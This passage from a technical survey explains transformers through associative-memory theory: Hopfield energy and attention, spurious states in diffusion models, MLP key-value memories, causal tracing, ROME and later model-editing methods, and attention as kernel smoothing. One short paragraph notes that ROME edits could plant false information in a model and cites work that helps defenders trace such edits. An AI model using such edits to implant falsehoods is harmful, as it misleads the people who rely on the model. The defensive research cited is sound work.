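This condition excludes the induction head, the best-understood mechanism in small language models. On the sequence A B C A, an induction head matches on A but copies B. A head that met the condition would write back A, because energy descent only makes the state more like the memory it already resembles. So these energy accounts establish an identity between attention and energy descent only for heads that meet the condition.

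### Fixed points of BERT heads

Ramsauer and colleagues applied the theory to BERT, an existing model that learns to fill in missing words and has no causal mask. Their energy function has three kinds of fixed point: one near the average of all patterns, metastable states near the average of a group of similar patterns, and states near a single pattern. To sort BERT's attention heads, they counted the fewest tokens whose attention weights total at least 0.9 and treated that count as the size of the state.

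In the first layer, most heads averaged over a very large number of tokens. Heads in layers 3 to 5 often averaged over large groups, and many in layers 6 to 8 attended to very few tokens. The last three layers mostly averaged over medium-sized groups.

This count describes the weights after one update, which may differ from the weights at the fixed point. At $\beta = 3$ in the table, the first update puts a weight of 0.858 on one pattern, so it takes both patterns to reach 0.9. At the fixed point, that pattern has a weight of 0.929 and is enough on its own. Researchers could also count the tokens without knowing about Hopfield networks.

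Ramsauer and colleagues obtained firmer evidence by setting $\beta$ to zero in one layer at a time, which forces every head in that layer to take a plain average, and testing the model on about 500 sequences. Performance barely changed for the first layer, as expected, because its heads were nearly averaging already. It dropped most for the last layers. If sharp attention were a sign of importance, the largest drop should have come from the middle layers instead. Some of the sharp heads may have been attending to sinks, though the researchers did not test this.

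Ramsauer and colleagues then trained a small BERT model whose first layer weighted positions with bell curves that were the same for every text. Each position's curve has two learned parameters. A head in the standard BERT-base model would therefore need 1,024 parameters in place of the 98,304 in its query and key matrices. The small model performed about as well as one with ordinary attention.

They also followed another small BERT model through training. All its heads began by averaging. After about 9,000 updates, many switched to attending to smaller groups of tokens, just as the loss fell sharply, and heads in the last layers kept changing for longer. The narrower attention is therefore learned. But this correlation, like the one between induction heads forming and loss falling, doesn't show that the switch caused the drop in loss.

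### Architectures built on the energy

Much of the later work built new networks instead of examining existing ones. Ramsauer and colleagues themselves designed "Hopfield layers" and used one to classify people's immune status from about 300,000 receptor sequences per person, of which only a few matter. On real data about cytomegalovirus infection, it scored 0.832 and a support vector machine scored 0.825, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That difference is well within the error. When the researchers planted a single motif in 0.1 percent of the sequences, the Hopfield layer had a much larger advantage, scoring 0.98 against the support vector machine's 0.58.

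Hoover, Liang and colleagues went further in 2023 with the Energy Transformer. According to *A Framework for Non-Linear Attention via Modern Hopfield Networks* (2025), it replaces the usual stack of layers with a single recurrent block that minimizes a designed energy. *Dense Associative Memories with Analog Circuits* (2025) describes a version that predicts the next token, whose energy has an attention term and a Hopfield term. Both terms act on the same state at once, whereas a standard block runs attention first and the MLP afterward. This network descends an energy because its designers built it to, which doesn't mean that GPT-2 does too.

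Masumura and Taki (2025), in *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, started from a detail that the usual derivation drops. A continuous Hopfield network can have a second set of variables, the hidden state, and it turns into ordinary attention only if the hidden state adjusts instantly. If the hidden state keeps some inertia, each layer computes its weights from a running average of attention scores:

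$$h_n = \alpha h_{n-1} + (1-\alpha)\, q_n K_n^\top, \qquad x_{n+1} = \alpha x_n + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{softmax}(h_n)\, V_n$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, half of a layer's score comes from that layer and the rest from earlier ones. The change adds no parameters, and it lowered perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) from 22.87 to 20.70 in GPT-2 small and from 20.85 to 19.61 in GPT-2 medium, but only from 14.49 to 14.29 in a Llama-style model. The tokens' vectors in GPT-2 medium also stayed more distinct, so the new layer counteracts the over-smoothing that graph researchers had described. Other researchers had already reused attention scores across layers without the Hopfield theory. Because Masumura and Taki don't tie the two weight matrices of their network, they also lose the guarantee that its energy decreases.

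Xu and colleagues tested whether the tied weights that their derivation requires would make language models perform much worse. They trained models with up to several hundred million parameters, replacing the attention layers of a Llama-style baseline with tied ones, which have about half as many parameters. Perplexity rose only slightly. A tied head can't do the copying step of an induction head by itself, so these models presumably copy in some other way, perhaps across several layers.

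The energy view also suggested taking more than one step per layer while keeping the memories fixed. With two steps, the tied attention layers could outperform the baseline, but three or more brought no consistent gain. Applying the same layer twice helped little or not at all, which suggests that holding the memories fixed matters. Tied MLPs did worse than the baseline at equal width and slightly better at equal parameter count, but with more computation. Of these architectures, this one is the best evidence that the equivalence was useful, because the derivation specified both which weights to share and what to repeat.

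Researchers have also used the energy function to derive other algorithms. Ren and colleagues derived attention layers from momentum, Nesterov's method and Newton's method, and described their experiments as preliminary support. Alswaidan and Varner added random noise to the Hopfield update so that it generates new patterns near the stored ones. Using 100 images of the digit 3 and no training, their method produced samples that scored 0.548 for novelty and 0.885 for diversity. Samples from a variational autoencoder, a standard generative network, scored 0.214 and 0.441.

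### Spurious states in diffusion models

The same memory theory led to a new finding about existing models of another kind. Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization to Generalization*, treat the training images as the stored memories and generation as an attempt to recall one. If a network fits its training images $x_\mu$ perfectly, its energy at noise variance $s^2$ is

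$$E(x) = -2s^2\log\sum_\mu \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x_\mu\rVert^2}{2s^2}\right)$$

For two "images" at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the only minimum is (0.5, 0.5) when $s^2$ is at least 0.5. This is the average from the worked example, and it counts as a spurious state here because neither training image is at that point.

In memory theory, spurious states appear once the number of patterns exceeds the network's capacity. Pham and colleagues therefore predicted that, as the training set grows, a diffusion model would first copy its training images, then also produce certain new images repeatedly, and finally produce a different image every time. Real networks are finite and don't fit their data perfectly, so they could have skipped the middle stage.

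Pham and colleagues trained models on subsets of four image collections, using 38 subset sizes per collection, from two images up to the full set. From each model they generated four times as many images as it had trained on. They called an image memorized if it closely matched a training image, spurious if it matched another generated image but no training image, and generalized if it matched neither. As the training set grew, memorized images became rarer and generalized ones more common, while the share of spurious images peaked at intermediate sizes. One model repeatedly drew a shirt with a single sleeve, although its training images showed shirts with two sleeves or none.

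The theory also implies that memorized and spurious images should attract nearby states, while generalized ones lie on a nearly flat surface. Pham and colleagues added noise to each image and measured how much of it the model could undo. The model could undo the most noise on memorized images, somewhat less on spurious ones, and much less on generalized ones. Another measure, the curvature of the energy, failed to separate the three groups at some training-set sizes. The evidence for Stable Diffusion, a large image generator, consists of a few hand-picked examples.

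The definitions leave some room for judgment, because the researchers set the cutoffs for a match by looking at the distribution of distances. They also found more spurious images near the peak when they generated more samples. In a later thesis, *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, Pham (2026) cautions that spurious states mark the onset of generalization but that the experiments don't prove they cause it.

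Even so, this is a much riskier prediction than anything that follows from the attention identity alone. A diffusion model's memories are its training data, which it must somehow hold in its weights, so researchers can vary the number of memories and observe the effect. In attention, the memories are the keys of the text in the prompt, and the identity holds for any text.

Pham's thesis extends the approach to diffusion models that generate text, and drops the energy function. Most modern networks, including transformers, don't satisfy the constraints that an energy function requires, so Pham defines an associative memory by its basins of attraction, the sets of damaged inputs that lead back to the same output. When Pham corrupted sentences and let the models repair them, models trained on little data restored training sentences far better than unseen ones. The gap shrank as the training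 data grew, until the models restored both about equally well.

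## Weight matrices as stored associations

In the Hopfield account, an attention head's memories are the keys computed from the prompt. The account doesn't cover facts a language model learned in training, such as which city the Space Needle is in. Those facts must be stored in the weights, and a theory of associative memory from the 1970s describes how a matrix could store them.

### How a matrix stores pairs

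To store a value $v_i$ under a key $k_i$, add their outer product to the matrix. Multiplying the matrix by a key then returns

$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top, \qquad W k_j = (k_j^\top k_j)\, v_j + \sum_{i \ne j} (k_i^\top k_j)\, v_i$$

If the keys have length 1, the first term is the right answer and the rest is interference. Take the values (3, 1) and (−1, 2) with the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1). The keys are orthogonal, so each one returns its own value exactly. If the second key is (0.6, 0.8) instead, the matrix is

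$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2.4 & -0.8 \\ 2.2 & 1.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the first key returns (2.4, 2.2), which is the first value plus 0.6 times the second.

At most $d$ keys can be exactly orthogonal in $d$ dimensions, but many more can be nearly orthogonal. Two random unit vectors typically have a dot product of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in magnitude, or 0.036 at GPT-2 small's width of 768. The interference from many pairs adds up, but a language model only has to give the right token a higher score than the others. If the values are also random unit vectors, each unrelated pair adds noise of about $1/d$ to a wrong token's score, and $N$ pairs together add about $\sqrt{N}/d$. The right token scores about 1, so it usually wins as long as $N$ is well below $d^2$. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) makes this precise by proving that,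 up to logarithmic factors, a matrix can store as many pairs as it has weights, provided that no two keys share a value.

Merely calling a weight matrix an associative memory fails the first test, because any matrix can be written as a sum of outer products. Training doesn't make the description more specific. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) shows that any linear layer trained by gradient descent can be written as a key-value memory over its training examples, since each update is the outer product of an error and an input. The description becomes falsifiable when it specifies which pairs the matrix holds.

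### MLP layers as key-value memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, made a claim of this kind about the MLP. Without its bias terms, an MLP layer computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(k_i^\top x)\, v_i$$

where $k_i$ is a row of $W_1$ and $v_i$ is the matching column of $W_2$. This resembles attention to a fixed set of learned keys and values, except that the weights don't have to sum to one. The formula holds for any weights. Geva and colleagues went further and proposed that each key detects a pattern in the text, while its value predicts what comes next.

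They tested this on a 16-layer model with 65,536 keys. For each of 160 randomly chosen keys, they collected the 25 training passages that activated it most and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key, with an average of 3.6 per key. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to surface features, such as a passage ending in "substitutes", while keys in the upper layers responded more often to topics, such as television shows.

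This part of the study had no untrained control, which matters most for the lower layers. A random key also responds more to some words than to others, so its top passages would probably share a last word too. Shared topics are harder to explain this way.

For the values, Geva and colleagues did compare their results with chance. They multiplied each value by the unembedding matrix and checked whether the top-scoring token was the one that followed the key's top passage. The two tokens almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. In the upper layers, agreement rose to 3.5 percent, far above the 0.0004 percent expected from a random guess, but over 96 percent of the values in those layers still failed the check.

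A single memory also rarely determines a layer's output. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of the 4,096 memories in a layer, and in at least 68 percent of cases the layer's top token differed from every memory's top token. Individual memories may still be useful units for interpretation. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares them with the features found by sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to split activations into meaningful parts.

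### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used the interpretation of weights as memory to edit a model's factual associations. They treated only $W_2$ as the memory and the whole vector of activations after the nonlinearity as its key, so a fact can involve many neurons at once.

To find where a model recalls a fact, they used a form of activation patching called causal tracing:

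1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record every activation.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "Space Needle", so that it usually fails to answer "Seattle".
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one of the recorded activations and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" traced 1,000 facts known to GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0 percent in the clean run, and adding noise to the subject's embeddings lowered it by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state at the last token of the subject, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring only MLP outputs recovered at most 6.6 points, and restoring only attention outputs recovered 1.6. The MLP and attention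 figures come from restoring ten neighboring layers together, because restoring these outputs in a single layer had almost no effect, so the experiment can only localize the effect to a range of layers.

Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers look up the subject's properties at its last token, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact. To test this, they derived a way to write a new fact into a single layer.

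Suppose that $W$ already stores the keys $K$ and values $V$ as well as possible, meaning that it minimizes $\lVert WK - V \rVert^2$. Then $WC = VK^\top$, where $C = KK^\top$. The edited matrix $\hat W$ should minimize the same error while satisfying $\hat W k_* = v_*$ for the new pair. With a vector $\Lambda$ of Lagrange multipliers for this constraint, the solution satisfies

$$\hat W C = V K^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$$

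Subtracting the first equation from this one gives

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

The change is a single outer product, so the method is called Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. The factor $C^{-1}$ reduces the change to the outputs for common keys. For example, suppose a matrix stores (3, 1) under (1, 0) and (−1, 2) under (0, 1), and the first key occurs nine times as often as the second. The matrix currently returns (2, 3) for the new key (1, 1), and the edit should make it return (3, 3). The formula changes the output for the common key by 0.1 and for the rare key by 0.9. An update along the new key would change both by 0.5.

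In a real model, Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from Wikipedia text. They computed $k_*$ by averaging the activations at the subject's last token over 50 random openings. They used gradient descent to find $v_*$, an output that made the model state the new fact without changing how it continued "Space Needle is a".

They tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of false statements they had written for this purpose. The first two columns of the table give the percentage of cases in which GPT-2 XL preferred the new, false answer to the true one. The last column gives the percentage in which it still preferred the true answer for similar subjects that the edit should not affect.

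| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND, a trained editing network | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Only ROME did well in all three columns. After it changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model generated text about his work with a fellow physician, while its description of the physicist Robert Millikan stayed the same. The edits work in only one direction, so changing the model's output about the Space Needle does not change its output when it is prompted for Seattle's iconic landmark.

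This is a strong result on the fourth test, since the tool came directly from the memory equations and outperformed simpler tools. But the derivation needs only a linear layer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies the same edit to several linear maps in Mamba, a recurrent architecture without attention. A successful edit shows that a layer can hold a fact, but not that the original fact was stored there.

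### Does tracing show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues compared tracing and editing results averaged over facts, and both methods had the strongest effects at the middle layers and the subject's last token. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared them fact by fact in GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers), using 652 facts that the model gets right. If a fact is stored in a certain layer, editing that layer should work especially well for that fact.

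The tracing effect did not predict whether an edit would succeed. At layer 6, where ROME usually edits this model, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and in most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent. Tracing located many facts outside the layers that ROME and related methods normally edit, yet editing those layers still worked.

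One weakness of this comparison is that ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with other measures of success, another dataset, GPT-2 XL and other editing methods. They also tried tasks closer to tracing, such as erasing a fact or making the model answer correctly despite the noise. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 percent of the variance.

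Hase and colleagues' explanation is that tracing shows which activations carry a fact during a run, whereas editing requires knowing where a change would alter the answer. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit in one layer can override what several others contribute. This fits the conjecture that any middle layer could store any fact. Hase and colleagues also defend tracing as a guide to which token to edit, since ROME works best at the last token of the subject.

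*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) instead attributes the problem to the localization method. It separates the components that look up a fact from those that extract it for the answer, and finds that causal tracing selects a larger share of the extraction components than of the lookup components. On this view, editing should target the lookup components. The comparison can't confirm that the paper's own method finds the right components, because that method selects lookup components by definition.

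Recent evidence suggests that tracing is too unstable to pick out a single layer. In examples from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), it placed the Eiffel Tower's location in layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how the prompt was worded. The relationship between tracing and editing scores also varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared the scores across layers in two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens, and found a correlation of 0.98 in one and 0.33 in the other.

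Inferring a fact's location from a successful edit is no safer. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied the 16 attention heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. With a standard intervention, changing these heads made a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful, while changing 16 random heads did much less. But when they optimized the intervention for each set of heads, the random heads often worked just as well. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that each did as well as fine-tuning across the whole model. Their experiment concerns heads and truthfulness rather than MLPs and facts, but ROME also optimizes the vector it inserts, so its success is weak evidence that Meng and colleagues had found where the model keeps its facts.

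### Model editing in 2025 and 2026

Later tests also found that model editing works less well than earlier evaluations had indicated. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested editing on questions that models had answered wrongly. Earlier evaluations had fed the model the correct answer's preceding tokens as it answered and had cut off its output at the correct length. Without this help, six methods had an average success rate of 38.5 percent on Llama-2-7b-chat, compared with about 96 percent in earlier reports. ROME did better than most, falling from 95.5 to 58.5 percent. After 1,000 edits in a row, average success was about 10 percent.

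Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, built a benchmark of more than 500,000 questions from real changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts. They found that editing methods did not scale well to so many updates, and that retrieving facts from an external store or continuing to fine-tune the model could work better.

The memory equations help explain why repeated edits fail. ROME's formula protects the keys counted in $C$, which come from ordinary text, but not the keys of earlier edits. MEMIT, a successor that spreads many edits over several layers, has the same problem when edits are made one at a time. AlphaEdit restricts each change to directions that leave the protected keys' outputs unchanged. As *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) explains, researchers must estimate these directions from a sample of keys, so edits still cause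 some damage, which can accumulate.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, derived an update that gives the same weights as making all the edits at once. Rearranged, it is

$$W_{j+1} = W_j + \lambda\,(v_{j+1} - W_j k_{j+1})\,k_{j+1}^\top A_{j+1}^{-1}, \qquad A_{j+1} = A_j + \lambda\, k_{j+1}k_{j+1}^\top$$

where $A_0$ is a multiple of $C$ and $\lambda$ sets how strongly new facts count. The matrix $A$ adds each edited key to the protected ones. Liu and colleagues prove upper bounds on how large the weights can grow after $t$ edits. The bound is proportional to $t$ for methods that ignore earlier edits, grows with $\log t$ for methods that only protect the earlier keys, and is constant for the new update.

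In Llama 3 8B, one-at-a-time MEMIT and AlphaEdit had both failed by 2,000 edits. With the new update, a version of MEMIT still had a success rate of 91.3 percent after 10,000 edits to Qwen3-8B. The model scored 70.5 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 72.5 percent after the first 1,000 edits. But only 49.0 percent of the edits carried over to paraphrases, and the score for leaving unrelated answers unchanged was 8.8 percent, down from 11.3 percent after 1,000 edits.

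Choosing layers separately for each fact may also help, even if tracing is a poor way to choose them. *HiEdit* (2026) chooses them with reinforcement learning. In its case studies, early and recent edits survived 20,000 updates, while other methods often lost the early ones or produced garbled text.

Removing dangerous knowledge is harder than replacing a fact, because an attacker may look for traces of the original. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier evaluation in which facts deleted with ROME and MEMIT could still be recovered through rephrased questions and from the model's hidden states. Editing can also remove too much. *Editing as Unlearning* (2025) combined 80 items to forget into 40 ROME edits, and one of its scores fell close to zero both on those items (0.011) and on material the model should have kept (0.006). With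 16 edits, the scores were 0.045 and 0.667. *GROM* (2026), which proposes a competing method and includes a test on hazardous biology questions, reports a far worse trade-off for ROME between forgetting and keeping other abilities.

ROME could also be used to plant false information in a model. Each edit adds a rank-one matrix, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this simple form to help defenders identify which layers someone has changed.

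### How an induction head's memories form

Other researchers have studied how training produces such memories. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) studied small two-layer transformers on artificial text. Most characters followed fixed statistics taken from Shakespeare, but within each sequence, each of a few "trigger" characters was always followed by the same character, chosen anew for that sequence. Predicting the characters that follow triggers requires an induction head. Two-layer models predicted them with over 95 percent accuracy, and one-layer models with about 55 percent.

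To make the matrices readable, Bietti and colleagues simplified the model. They froze the embeddings and some other matrices at random values, which keeps the vectors nearly orthogonal. The induction head then needs only three memories:

$$W_K^{(1)} = \sum_t p_t\, p_{t-1}^\top, \qquad W_K^{(2)} = \sum_a e_a (R_1 e_a)^\top, \qquad W_O^{(2)} = \sum_a u_a (R_2 e_a)^\top$$

Here $p_t$ is the embedding of position $t$, $e_a$ and $u_a$ are the input and output embeddings of token $a$, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ are frozen random matrices. The previous-token head uses the first memory. The induction head uses the second for matching and the third, the output memory, for copying.

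Gradient descent naturally builds sums of this form. For a matrix $W$ that predicts an output token from an input token $z$, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_W L = \sum_k \mathbb{E}_z\!\left[\big(\hat p(k \mid z) - p(k \mid z)\big)\, u_k e_z^\top\right]$$

where $\hat p$ is the model's probability and $p$ the true one. A training step therefore strengthens the pair $(z, k)$ whenever the model underestimates how often $k$ follows $z$.

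This still doesn't guarantee that a trained model contains the three proposed memories, so Bietti and colleagues tested for them with memory-recall probes. A probe feeds each stored key to the matrix and counts how often the intended partner gets the highest score. A random matrix would score only at chance, about 1 in 65 for the output memory, which gives the probe the untrained control that the second test requires.

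The probes showed that the model learns from the top down. The output memory could form while attention was still almost uniform, but the two attention memories did not form until the output memory had. It was also easier to learn the second-layer attention memory before the first-layer one than the reverse. Bietti and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, one gradient step on each matrix in this order is enough to produce an induction head.

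Later in training, the match weakened slightly as the scores for the output memory and the feed-forward layer declined, probably because the two began to share work. Position encoding also matters, since *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) found that a model with absolute positions lost accuracy as sequences grew longer, while one with relative positions stayed stable.

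### How many facts fit

The theory also makes a quantitative prediction, so it is a good case for the third test. Nichani and colleagues prove that the number of pairs an MLP can store is also proportional to its number of parameters, up to logarithmic factors. Their construction reduces interference in the same way as Krotov and Hopfield's network, by using the nonlinearity to raise the overlap between keys to a power. When they trained linear and MLP memories of many sizes, the largest number of pairs each could recall with 99 percent accuracy grew as predicted.

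They then moved to a task closer to factual recall. Each sequence contained a subject and a relation, such as a country and "capital", among random tokens, and a one-layer transformer had to give the matching answer. They proved that such a model can store every fact if it has enough attention weights or enough MLP weights, as long as attention can also separate the subject and relation from the noise. In trained models, the number of facts stored grew linearly with the total parameter count across many model shapes. With 1,024 facts, a model could make up for having fewer MLP weights by having more attention weights.

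This trade-off complicates the idea that facts are stored in MLPs. If either part can store them, a fact's location depends on the particular model's shape and training, and only experiments on that model can find it. Nichani and colleagues leave open whether larger language models use similar memories.

Nichani and colleagues also analyzed how such a model learns, after removing the softmax and making the embeddings orthogonal. When there are many more subjects than relations, the model first learns to use only the relation. Asked for the capital of France, it would name the capital of a random country. They call this a "hallucination" stage. With eight possible answers per relation, the loss stayed for a while at $\log 8$, or about 2.08, which is the loss from guessing randomly among them. A model with softmax attention and random embeddings went through a similar stage before it learned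 to use the subject.

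## Attention as kernel smoothing

A weight matrix holds what a model learned in training, whereas attention averages over the contents of the prompt. In 1964, the statisticians E. A. Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson each proposed predicting an unknown quantity by averaging the outcomes of known cases, with more weight on cases similar to the new one. Attention is a special case of their formula, but it is much less clear whether trained models use it the way a statistician would.

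### From smoothing to softmax

Given cases $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ with outcomes $y_1, \ldots, y_n$, the Nadaraya-Watson estimate for a new case $x$ is

$$\hat y(x) = \frac{\sum_i K(x, x_i)\, y_i}{\sum_j K(x, x_j)}$$

The kernel $K$ measures similarity. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\lVert x - x_i\rVert^2/2h^2)$, where the bandwidth $h$ sets how quickly the influence of a case $x_i$ falls with its distance from $x$.

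Kernel smoothing becomes attention when the new case is a query, the known cases are keys, the outcomes are values, and the kernel is $K(q,k) = \exp(q^\top k/\sqrt{d_k})$. This gives the softmax formula whatever the model's weights, and a causal mask only limits which cases are included. Yao-Hung Hubert Tsai and colleagues gave an early version of this reading in *Transformer Dissection* (2019).

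The attention kernel is not quite Gaussian, because a dot product depends on length as well as distance. Expanding $\lVert q-k\rVert^2$ gives

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{q^\top k}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right) = \exp\!\left(\frac{\lVert q\rVert^2}{2\sqrt{d_k}}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert q-k\rVert^2}{2\sqrt{d_k}}\right)\exp\!\left(\frac{\lVert k\rVert^2}{2\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

The factor that depends only on the query is the same for every key, so it cancels when the weights are normalized. If all keys have the same length, the factor that depends only on the key cancels too, and attention is exactly Gaussian smoothing with $h^2 = \sqrt{d_k}$. Otherwise, longer keys get extra weight regardless of the query.

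Because attention weights depend on key length, they can rank keys in the opposite order to a Gaussian kernel. With $d_k = 2$, the query (1, 0) and the keys (1, 0) and (3, 0), a Gaussian kernel gives 0.804 of the weight to the first key, which is identical to the query. Attention gives 0.804 to the second key because it is longer. Bismuth linked this dependence on key length to attention sinks in graph transformers.

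Adding a dimension to the keys and query always restores the Gaussian form, but it changes which keys are close. If $R$ is the length of the longest key, appending $\sqrt{R^2 - \lVert k\rVert^2}$ to every key $k$ and 0 to the query leaves the dot products unchanged and gives every key length $R$. The same head is then an exact Gaussian smoother in the larger space. In the example, the squared distances change from 0 and 4 to 8 and 4, so the long key becomes the nearer one. The attention weights therefore don't determine which key is nearest.

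Some researchers use the Gaussian form for computation instead of interpretation. *Improved Algorithms for Kernel Matrix-Vector Multiplication Under Sparsity Assumptions* (2025) modifies BERT's keys and queries to build a Gaussian kernel matrix. *Kernel-based Interpolatory Methods for Context Compression of Attention Mechanisms* (2026) uses the factorization above to compress long contexts.

### Bandwidth

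Take the query (1, 0) and three keys of length 1: (0.8, 0.6), (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). Let their values be 9, 3 and 0. The Gaussian weights depend on the bandwidth as follows:

| $h$ | Weight on 9 | Weight on 3 | Weight on 0 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 9.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.957 | 0.039 | 0.004 | 8.73 |
| 1 | 0.590 | 0.265 | 0.145 | 6.10 |
| 2.83 | 0.364 | 0.330 | 0.306 | 4.27 |

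A narrow bandwidth copies the nearest neighbor's value, and a wide one approaches the plain average, which is 4 here. Setting the bandwidth $h$ is equivalent to setting the inverse temperature of a Hopfield network, with $\beta = 1/h^2$. The last row uses the bandwidth of a transformer head with 64 dimensions. If its queries and keys had length 1, such a head would do little more than average the values.

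*Multi-Head Attention as Ensemble Nadaraya-Watson Estimation* (2026) instead calls $1/\sqrt{d_k}$ the bandwidth and concludes that a larger $d_k$ makes attention more selective. For fixed dot products, a larger $d_k$ makes attention less selective, because dividing the scores by a larger number brings them closer together.

Statisticians choose a bandwidth to balance two errors, since a narrow one makes the estimate depend on a few noisy cases and a wide one blurs real differences. This theory may not apply to attention heads, because it assumes that the outcomes are noisy observations of a single quantity, and a head's values are learned vectors that need not be estimates of anything. *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) also points out that classical smoothing measures similarity by distance between inputs alone, whereas training fits attention's similarity measure to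 the outcomes. The identity by itself therefore excludes no network and fails the first test.

### Sparse attention from kernels with bounded support

A Gaussian kernel never reaches zero, just as softmax never gives a token zero weight. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (Santos, Gonçalves et al., 2026) works out what happens with kernels that do reach zero at a finite distance.

The simplest is the Epanechnikov kernel, $[1 - \lVert k-q\rVert^2/h^2]_+$, where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. For queries and keys of length 1,

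$$1 - \frac{\lVert k-q\rVert^2}{h^2} = \frac{2}{h^2}\, q^\top k + 1 - \frac{2}{h^2}$$

so the weight rises linearly with the attention score once the score passes a threshold. A fixed bandwidth can fail completely. In the example above, the nearest key is at a squared distance of 0.4, so with $h = 0.5$ no key is in range and the formula divides zero by zero.

Santos and colleagues therefore choose $h$ separately for each query, so that the thresholded scores sum to one. They show that this gives sparsemax, an attention function that dates from 2016:

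$$\mathrm{sparsemax}(z)_i = [z_i - \tau]_+, \qquad \text{with } \tau \text{ chosen so that the weights sum to 1}$$

The three scores in the example are 0.8, 0 and −0.6. The threshold is $\tau = -0.1$, which gives weights of 0.9, 0.1 and exactly 0, and an output of 8.4. The matching bandwidth is 1.48. Raising the kernel to a power $r$ gives the $\alpha$-entmax family of functions, with $\alpha = 1 + 1/r$. As $r$ grows, the kernel approaches the Gaussian and the attention function approaches softmax. Researchers studying Hopfield networks had already used the same functions for exact retrieval.

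The experiments used Memory Mosaics, a transformer variant that performs kernel regression by design. It normalizes its keys and uses the same vector as query and key. In a test of learning artificial languages in context, models trained on 1,000 examples were 94.2 percent accurate with sparsemax, 93.9 percent with a Gaussian kernel and 84.3 percent with a fixed-bandwidth Epanechnikov kernel. An ordinary transformer reached 54.5 percent, so the architecture mattered far more than the choice between the two best kernels. With 40,000 examples, the transformer, sparsemax and the Gaussian kernel all scored about 95 percent.

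The choice of kernel mattered more for long inputs. On a recall task 32 times longer than those in training, the kernel with $r = 3$ gave exactly the right answer 61 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for a Gaussian kernel restricted to the 32 nearest keys. On simple stories, most kernels reached about the same loss once the models had 12 layers. None of the models had more than a billion parameters.

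Most of the successful functions predate the derivation. The derivation explains why they produce zeros and why an adaptive bandwidth helps. It also suggested a new function, ReLUmax, which generally did slightly worse than the existing ones.

### In-context learning as kernel regression

If a prompt contains labeled examples, the smoothing formula suggests that the model learns in context by comparing the new input with each example and taking a weighted vote among their labels. *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) made this idea precise by building on Xie and colleagues' Bayesian account of in-context learning.

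They assume that pretraining text comes from a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state changes from word to word and determines which words are likely. Each task has its own starting state, a delimiter separates the examples in a prompt, and different tasks produce sufficiently different text. Let $T_x$ be the matrix that describes how reading $x$ changes the probabilities of the hidden states, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance of its entries over pretraining text. Their kernel and prediction are

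$$K(x,x') = \mathrm{vec}(T_x)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, \mathrm{vec}(T_{x'}), \qquad \hat y = \frac{\sum_i K(x_{\text{test}},x_i)\, e(y_i)}{\sum_i K(x_{\text{test}},x_i)}$$

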